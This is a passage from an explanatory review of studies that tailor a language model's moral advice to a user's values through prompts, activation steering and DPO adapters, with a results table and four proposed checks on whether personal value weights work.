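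Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined this prompt with two ways of changing the model itself. In *activation steering*, they recorded how the model's internal activity differs between answers that express a value and answers that don't, then added that difference to the activity while the model was writing. The second method uses DPO to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters, for each value. An AI rater scored how strongly each response expressed the values relevant to the dilemma. The table shows the rank correlation between those scores and the user's profile, and the average quality of the reasoning, which another AI model rated from 1 to 5.

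| Method | Match with profile | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Adapters and selected values | 0.52 | 3.41 |

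The full profile did worse than the selected values although it contains more information. Poole and Jahanbakhsh explain that most of the 19 values have no bearing on a given dilemma and dilute those that do. Their smaller test suggests this is only part of the reason. When they removed the list of low-priority values from the prompt, the match fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as the full profile. So naming the two most important relevant values wasn't enough. The model did better when the prompt also included what the person would give up, which is closer to stating a trade-off. The selected values also beat the full profile on two other models, by 0.54 to 0.40 on Qwen3-8B and by 0.35 to 0.21 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

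The model was hardest to steer towards self-enhancement values, such as power, wealth and achievement. Even with adapters and selected values, the match was 0.41 for people whose top value was power over others, compared with 0.61 for those whose top value was protecting nature. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that ordinary training has made the model cautious and considerate, so values that fit this default are easier for it to express. The same difficulty could affect any moral view that the original developers' training discouraged.

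These figures come from AI raters, and the system that chose the target values also chose which values to score the responses on. In a separate check, 51 people rated the target values at 4.62 out of 6 in responses written with the selected values in the prompt and 4.44 in responses written without them, so they noticed the change, but it was small. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't repeat this check for the adapters, which had the highest match.

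### Four checks on the result

A developer can test whether the weights produce the intended responses in four ways. The most basic is to check whether the responses agree with the person's judgments on prompts that weren't used to find the weights. For each prompt, the person chooses between the model's answer and one that gives different advice, without knowing which is the model's. People reverse some of their own choices, so the developer should ask some questions twice and treat the rate at which the person repeats their choice as the highest agreement the model can realistically reach.

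In the heart transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues tested fitted weights on new choices by the same people, but did not have a language model act on them. None of the experiments in this section compared a model's responses with the judgments of the people whose profiles it used. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they aim to express a person's values, not to predict that person's choices. Russo and colleagues used real judgments, but only as totals for each dilemma.

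High agreement on new cases can come from moral views that nearly everyone shares. The developer should therefore repeat the test with equal weights and with another person's weights, and look at the prompts where the advice differs. Suppose the advice from a person's own weights differs from the advice from a stranger's weights on 40 of 200 prompts, and the person prefers the advice from their own weights on 28 of the 40. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the person prefers the advice from their own weights on only 22, there is little evidence that personal weights helped, however high the agreement over all 200 prompts.

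Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared their methods with a model given no profile and one given only demographic information. Russo and colleagues compared theirs with pooled models and with profiles built from the moral foundations. Neither group tested equal weights or a stranger's profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh could test strangers' profiles without generating new responses, because they have responses for 152 people to every test dilemma and could score each response against the other 151 profiles.

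The third check is to change one weight slightly and measure the effect. For a policy that exactly maximises the weighted reward with a KL penalty, the covariance matrix of the value rewards determines the effect of a small change in the weights. Its diagonal entries are variances, which can't be negative, so raising the weight on one value can't lower that value's level. If a higher care weight makes responses less caring, the method isn't following the weighted reward. In the father's case, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, β = 0.1 and the original reference model, raising the care weight to 0.75 should raise the care level from 0.663 to 0.677. The developer would need more than a thousand responses at each setting to detect such a small change reliably.

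*VC-Soup* reports a check of this kind with larger steps. As the merging weight on helpfulness rose, helpfulness rose steadily and harmlessness fell. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's selection method would fail the check by design, because a small change in a user's score has no effect until it changes which values the prompt lists, and then the advice may change abruptly.

Finally, the developer should ask for the person's own verdict on reflection, which none of these studies did. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told the participants who rated responses to ignore whether they themselves agreed. Immediate approval wouldn't be enough, because responses that match a person's values are likely to be more persuasive to them, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn. It would be better to show the person several unlabelled responses, each with the best argument against it, ask which one they would want the assistant to give,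 and ask again a week later.

If the person rejects the response that their weights favour, the developer should show them how it scored on each value. They may find the response disloyal even though its loyalty score is 0.9, in which case the loyalty reward function is faulty. If they accept all the scores and still reject the response, either the weights are wrong or a weighted sum can't express their morality.
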